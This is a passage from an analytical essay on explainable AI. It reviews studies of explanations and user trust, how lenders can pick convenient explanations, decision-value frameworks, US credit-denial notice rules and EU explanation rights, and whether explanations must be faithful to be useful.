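In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert varied the model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations separately. They kept the data from 286 of the 327 people they recruited. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the classifier, some saw highlights on random words, and some saw no highlights.

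The researchers checked that the explanations differed in faithfulness. When they gave the classifiers only the four words from a faithful explanation, the outputs stayed the same at least 97% of the time. With four random words, the figure was 72% to 77%. The table shows the average trust participants reported in a questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
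|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Trust changed when the researchers changed the classifier's accuracy, so at least some of it was warranted. But explanations don't seem to have caused the change. From the best classifier to the worst, trust fell by 1.0 without explanations and by 0.8 with faithful ones. Participants had already judged every tweet themselves, so they could notice the classifier's mistakes without help. For the classifier with 76% accuracy, explanations made of random words reduced trust, but faithful ones did not. For the best classifier, participants reported less trust with either kind of explanation than with none.

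Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often people gave up a correct judgement to follow the classifier's mistake. With the best classifier, people did this in 36% of possible cases when they saw a faithful explanation, 17% when they saw random words and 6% when they saw no explanation. The group that saw no explanation had reported the most trust but was the least likely to follow the classifier's mistakes. However, because this classifier was so accurate, each person had only about one chance to follow a mistake, and the team found the measure ambiguous and highly variable.

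A person can be right to follow a model that turns out to be wrong. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, argues in a 2023 blog post that people should follow a model if they correctly think it is more likely to be right than they are. Common measures of reliance, she argues, would still count this as overreliance whenever the model was wrong. Participants who deferred to a classifier with 97% accuracy may have been making this kind of reasonable choice.

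A larger trial tested whether explanations help people notice that a model is biased. It included 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, who read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from a standard model for some cases and from a systematically biased one for others. A randomly chosen 226 of them also received explanations based on the chest X-rays.

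| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were about 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful effect. But even with explanations, clinicians using the biased model were well below the accuracy they had reached alone. The clinicians judged written cases, with no real patient at risk, so the trial measured how much they relied on the model more than whether they trusted it.

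Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, analysed 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.22. They call this moderate, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. A higher correlation would not necessarily be better, because the analysis did not measure whether the models deserved the extra trust.

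*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examined task performance rather than trust. People given AI support with explanations did better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people given the AI's output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

Language models may be open to the same effect as people. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models read well-written explanations of forecasts of a household's energy use. When the models had to estimate how large a forecast's error was, they were right 39.2% of the time with an explanation and 41.7% with the same data but no explanation. Explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' stated confidence. A placebo test showed that this increase came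 from the presence of text, whatever its content. These results are only weak evidence about human readers, but they are a reason for caution when using a language model to check explanations on people's behalf.

### When the explainer and the reader want different things

People also judge an explanation by who gives it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations did little to change the residents' view of the tool. They trusted it mainly because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a profit-seeking company.

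*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most helpful explanation, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A developer looking for faults in their own model is in a cooperative setting. When a bank refuses a loan, the setting is adversarial, because the applicant could use the explanation to challenge the decision and the bank would rather give one that nobody can contest.

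A bank explaining a credit decision can often hide important information without stating anything false. The bank chooses the explanation method and its settings, and often the data the method compares the applicant with. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could pick the one least likely to cause trouble. Hullman, who heard co-author Ulrike von Luxburg speak about the problem, writes that a company can produce "something faithful by some definition while hiding important information".

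The bank also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but SHAP could still explain the same prediction differently for each model. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model also worked for another. A bank with several equally accurate models could therefore keep the one with the most convenient explanations, and an outsider would struggle to show that the choice was improper. A company could even design a model to mislead explanation methods.

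People have a reason to explain themselves honestly when they expect to deal with each other again. A doctor who invents reasons will eventually lose the trust of colleagues who check them. But an applicant refused by a bank may never deal with it again and usually can't test its explanation. So the sentence "the delinquency and the inquiries were enough for refusal" may deserve more belief when the bank's engineer writes it than when its complaints department does, even though its truth doesn't depend on who writes it.

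An independent examiner could check the bank's explanations by submitting files to the model and recording its decisions. But Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination. The bank has no interest in choosing explanations that reveal discrimination, but the examiner can design tests to detect it.

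This is good advice for an examiner who wants to know how the model treats groups of people, but they go too far in concluding that the explanations are then useless. An applicant wants to know about one refusal, and a specific explanation commits the bank to a claim. If the bank writes that correcting the utilisation and the delinquency would have led to approval, the examiner can check this with a single altered file. The examiner cannot learn from that check which other true explanations the bank decided not to send.

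A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the reference applicant and the form of the explanation in advance, or by requiring the bank to list every pair of corrections that would have led to approval. The bank would still be free to choose among equally accurate models. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society that doesn't want the bank to have any such freedom would have to forbid black-box models for these decisions and require readable ones. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this when the parties have opposed interests.

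## Can the purpose of an explanation settle the criterion?

A regulator that fixed the reference applicant and the form of every refusal notice would need a reason for its choices. Many researchers think that reason has to come from the explanation's purpose. On this view, the criterion for a good explanation depends on its use, and no general criterion exists.

Haufe and colleagues argue for this by comparing what different people ask about a model. A regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model. A doctor may want to know whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance. A developer may only want a list of the features the model uses, so they can drop the rest. A suppressor variable belongs on the developer's list but could mislead the doctor, so no single explanation answers all three questions.

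### From a question to a formal problem

Haufe and colleagues propose developing explanation methods in six steps:

1. Find out what information users and other stakeholders need in a particular use.
2. Turn that need into a formal problem with stated requirements.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data with known right answers.
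6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Developers of popular methods have often started with step 3 and looked for uses afterwards. One exception is Karimi and colleagues' work on recourse, which means finding the smallest intervention that would change a model's decision. Their formal problem includes a causal model of how the features affect each other.

The loan example shows why the causal model matters. A second applicant has a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency but no recent inquiries, and is refused with a score of 7. Lowering the utilisation would bring the score down to 3, enough for approval. But if the applicant lowers it by applying for new credit cards, the applications add recent inquiries, which bring the score to 5.5, and the lender refuses again. Karimi and colleagues showed that recourse in general requires perfect knowledge of such causal links,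 which observational data alone cannot provide. They then developed methods for people with partial knowledge. Asking only for "actionable explanations" would not have revealed this difficulty.

The first two steps still depend on judgement. Haufe and colleagues accept that nobody can formally validate how a need is translated into a formal problem, and they recommend that teams from several disciplines seek consensus. But two teams could interview the same applicants and formalise "What should I change?" differently. One might minimise the number of changes, while the other might minimise the time they take. Both teams would have followed the six steps, but they could recommend different changes to the same person.

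### What an explanation is worth to a decision-maker

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. To use their approach, someone has to list the possible actions and the possible states of the world, and give a utility u(a, s) to each action a in each state s. An ideal decision-maker sees some information V, works out how likely each state is and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The value of the information is

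value of V = R(V) − R(nothing)

R(V) = average over v of [max over a of E(u(a, s) | V = v)]

R(nothing) = max over a of E(u(a, s))

R(nothing) is the best the decision-maker can do knowing only how common each state is.

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if it finds a disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, while doing no biopsy has a utility of 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients are ill. A biopsy then has an expected utility of 0.4, so a doctor with no other information should never do one, and gets 0.5. Now suppose half of the patients have a patch on their scan, and 70% of these are ill, compared with 10% of the others. The ideal doctor does a biopsy only on patients with a patch, which gives an average utility of 0.7 for them and 0.5 for the others. The overall average is 0.6, so the scan raises the expected utility by 0.1.

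An explanation that marks the patch cannot help an ideal doctor who already has the scan, because it comes from the scan and the model's prediction and so adds no new information. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for every explanation computed from the features and the prediction. Explanations can help only because people do not make full use of the information they have. A real doctor who overlooked the patches and did no biopsies would average 0.5, and a map marking the patches could raise that average by 0.1.

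For this reason, the framework has three measures.

| Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Theoretical value | An ideal decision-maker with all the features, against one with no information |
| Human-complementary value | An ideal decision-maker with all the features, against one who sees only what people decided without the explanation |
| Behavioural value | Real people with the explanation, against real people without it |

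The theoretical value doesn't depend on the explanation. It measures how much there is to gain from using the features well, so researchers can check whether a task is worth studying before they test any explanations. In a version of the biopsy problem based on hospital records and chest X-rays, the value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and heat maps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effects of explanations ranged from a 2-point loss in accuracy to a 1-point gain. The human-complementary values suggest that the results differed because people judging deception had made little use of the information in the text, while the explanations of product reviews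 added almost nothing to what people had already worked out.

The ideal decision-maker, which knows how every piece of information relates to the state of the world, is a less natural standard for the refused applicant. An ideal applicant could tell from the file whether correcting the utilisation and the delinquency would lead to approval, because it would already know how files lead to decisions. Real applicants ask for an explanation because they don't know this.

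The framework can handle such questions if the uncertain state is a fact about the model. In one test, a language model standing in for a human judge had to decide whether a small language model's training data had included toxic comments. It saw a text and the most important features inside the small model. Seeing one feature did not improve its accuracy, but seeing five improved it by 4 percentage points.

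A lender and an applicant may also disagree about the utilities. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing explanations under a range of utilities. If one explanation provides more useful information under all of them, the disagreement doesn't matter. If not, someone has to decide whose utilities to use.

### What the listener already believes

People also differ in what they know before they read an explanation. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanations but argue that a definition must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact an explanation could offer. They use this to argue that the outputs of large language models are hard to explain well.

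*Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) gives an earlier definition that also depends on the listener. Under this definition, a person needs an explanation when their beliefs do not lead them to expect the model's output. The explanation must address what puzzled them, and a fair explanation must also reveal any prejudicial factors that affect them.

Suppose two people have the refused applicant's file. One knows about all four problems but thinks lenders ignore inquiries. The other knows how lenders treat each feature but believes the credit card is paid off, so the high utilisation surprises them. The first needs to hear about the inquiries and the second about the utilisation, even though the model and the file are the same. Under such a definition, an auditor cannot judge the notice without knowing who will read it. A lender that sends thousands of notices would have to assume a typical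 reader, and someone would have to decide what that reader believes.

Beliefs can help select which facts to mention, but they don't determine what is true. If the model didn't use inquiries, telling the first person that inquiries counted would be an error, even if it resolved the puzzle.

### US credit denial notices

The law gives lenders' explanations a more definite purpose. Since 1976, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to state the reasons for refusing credit. Shanklin and colleagues use these explanations to test how far a real setting can narrow the choice between faithfulness measures.

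The official interpretation of the regulation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation does not require a particular method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. In both, the lender chooses the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

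In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, said that the duty to give reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its effects, but kept the duty to give reasons. The statute and the official interpretation remain in effect.

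The notices are mainly meant to discourage lenders from discriminating, by making them explain their decisions, and to tell applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct errors in their file.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing the notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, and uses Shapley values to divide it among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice with the best score on a variant of faithfulness correlation, which lets them examine each choice separately.

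They argue that the setting supports a reference applicant close to the approval standard. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and the first official example uses people at or just above the passing score. The notice is also meant to educate applicants, which favours showing them what separates them from approval rather than from an outstanding file. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

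In the loan example, this narrows the choice but does not settle it. The reference applicant we have used so far scores 0, far from the cut-off of 5. The following approved applicants are closer to the cut-off, and each differs from the refused applicant in only two features.

| Adverse features of the reference applicant | Score | Reasons in the notice, with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| History and utilisation | 4 | Delinquency (3), inquiries (2.5) |
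| History and delinquency | 3 | Utilisation (4), inquiries (2.5) |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 3 | History (4), inquiries (2.5) |
| History and inquiries | 2.5 | Utilisation (4), delinquency (3) |
| Utilisation and inquiries | 2.5 | History (4), delinquency (3) |

Each reference leads to a different notice. If "close" means close in score, the first applicant is the right reference, and the notice names the delinquency and the inquiries. If it means having the fewest differences, all five are equally good. An average of approved applicants near the cut-off would mix these profiles in proportions that depend on who applies.

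The setting also doesn't determine how to treat joint effects. With the original reference applicant, the procedure gives the split attribution, so a two-reason notice leaves out utilisation. Yet correcting utilisation alone would lower the score by more than correcting either stated reason. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, which is sensible if "principal reasons" are the largest shares of responsibility, but the regulation doesn't define them that way.

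Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not work in every case. Suppose the lender added 4 points if either the history or the utilisation was adverse, instead of only when both were. For someone with both problems, correcting one would leave all 4 points in place. This method would therefore give both features 0, and the notice might omit them, although together they added more points than the delinquency. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the educational purpose counts against the Wells Fargo ranking but does not provide a rule to replace it.

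Even the educational purpose can require different explanations, depending on what the applicant wants to do. Someone checking the file for errors should look first at the entries with the largest individual effects. Someone planning to apply again needs a set of changes that leads to approval. Correcting the utilisation alone would not be enough, because the score would still be 5.5. In this example, the lender could avoid the choice by listing all four features, but real credit models use many more features than a short notice can include.

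### The European duty to explain

European law describes the purpose of an explanation more directly. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the technology law society SCL in *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The customer relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

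The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The ruling also requires the explanation to be accurate, since the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (quoted from the judgment in *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, on the German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen). The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), also deals with trade secrets and with verifying the accuracy of the information a company provides.

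A notice that lists only "delinquency" and "inquiries" could meet the US requirement, because the lender need not describe how those factors counted. It might well fall short in Europe, because it does not describe the procedure. But an applicant can challenge the refusal without knowing whether the lender multiplies two numbers or looks up the result in a table. An explanation's purpose can therefore help decide how much detail about the procedure is relevant, but it does not by itself determine how many people must understand the explanation, or how well, for it to be good enough.

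Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so the ruling on data protection may matter more for many credit decisions.

An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for many high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date for this group as 2 December 2027 in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is less clear whether applicants can use it before then.

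### Useful but false

An explanation can serve its purpose well without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. The system highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they tend to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. They do better at their task, although every explanation gives a false account of what the model relied on.

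Suppose the model answers about 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and punctuation is highlighted exactly when it is wrong. Someone who always follows the model is right about 80% of the time, while someone who reverses its answer whenever punctuation is highlighted is always right. If each correct answer has a utility of 1, the highlights have a behavioural value of about 0.2, the most any explanation could add. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's performance with an explanation is not evidence of its faithfulness.

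The case is fictional, but the experiment with hotel reviews included a milder real version. Some participants saw highlights on randomly chosen words, and their accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. LIME heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. A researcher who looked only at people's performance would have to call the random highlights a success.

A defender of the purpose-based view can accept this result. If the only aim is to help people decide when to follow the model, the punctuation marks work well as a warning. Guo and colleagues regard faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. But the system could give the same help truthfully by displaying "this answer is probably wrong". Presenting the warning as the model's reasons adds a false claim without helping people any further.

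A better reply describes the purpose more fully. The highlighted punctuation would not help a developer who wants to fix the model's errors, because removing the commas would change nothing. An applicant who wants to know which corrections would lead to approval needs a true answer about the model. For such purposes, an explanation is useful because it is accurate, and Jacovi and Goldberg's example fails.

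*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested one of these purposes, helping people predict what a model will do. When language models explained their answers, both people and language-model judges became better at predicting how the models would answer altered questions. However, the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions, so this purpose is still too vague to serve as a criterion.

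Shanklin and colleagues give purpose a more limited role. It helps determine what an explanation claims, but the model's behaviour determines whether that claim is true. This resolves the punctuation example, because if highlighting a comma means that the comma mattered to the answer, the claim is false no matter how helpful the explanation is.

Some designers want explanations to depart further from the model's workings. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed six nursing staff and six AI experts, and observed the nurses at work. They propose explanations that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" If a system recommends a different dose of a drug, for example, a nurse would read the medical reasons for the change instead of a list of SHAP values. Where appropriate, they would prioritize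 contextual plausibility over exhaustive detail about the algorithm.

That is helpful if the nurse wants to know whether the dose is reasonable. It is riskier if the nurse also uses the text to decide when the system might be wrong, because the medical reasons could be sound in general even if the model responded to an error in the patient's record. Meske and colleagues present their approach as a complement to existing methods and acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is a problem.

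People also use explanations for purposes the designer did not plan for. An applicant might pass a refusal notice to a lawyer looking for discrimination, or to a credit bureau checking for errors. A false statement about the model that happened to help the applicant may mislead these readers, while a true one can still help them even if it leaves out something they need. This is a good reason to require truth separately rather than rely on usefulness in one task.

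### Verified systems instead of explanations

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that most users need to know that qualified experts have tested a model, but do not need explanations of it. Doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials showed that it works. Patients understand even less about it, but they can rely on doctors and pharmacists.

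Under this proposal, experts in each field would set standard tests, review a system's outputs and certify how well it performs under controlled conditions. Developers would keep records of its accuracy in different settings, and other experts could challenge the results. Researchers would still study the insides of models to find faults or change how the models behave, but they would not present the findings to users as reasons for a decision.

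The proposal fits some of the evidence on trust. In the trial with 457 clinicians, explanations did not protect people from a biased model, but testing before use might have exposed the bias. Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a system may learn more from a good test than from any explanation of a single output.

One objection is that experts could check explanations as well as outputs. The paper replies that an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only produces "expert-endorsed misinformation". This reply overlooks limited claims, as does the paper's dilemma between deep and superficial explanations. For example, an expert can submit altered files to verify which corrections would have led to approval, even if nobody understands the rest of the model.

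Verification is also harder for loans than for drugs. In a clinical trial, researchers can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. A lender can learn from its approved loans which applicants it should have refused, but it can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The biopsy example has the same gap, since a doctor who does no biopsy doesn't learn whether the patient was ill.

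Finally, a certificate describes how a system performs over many cases, and it may not help with a mistake in one of them. The applicant in the earlier example had a short history, high utilisation, a delinquency and no inquiries. If the utilisation entry is a reporting error, the correct score is 3 and the lender should have approved the loan. The model still worked as its testers intended, so a certificate of its accuracy would be justified. But the applicant needs to know that the model used the utilisation entry, because otherwise they have no reason to check it.
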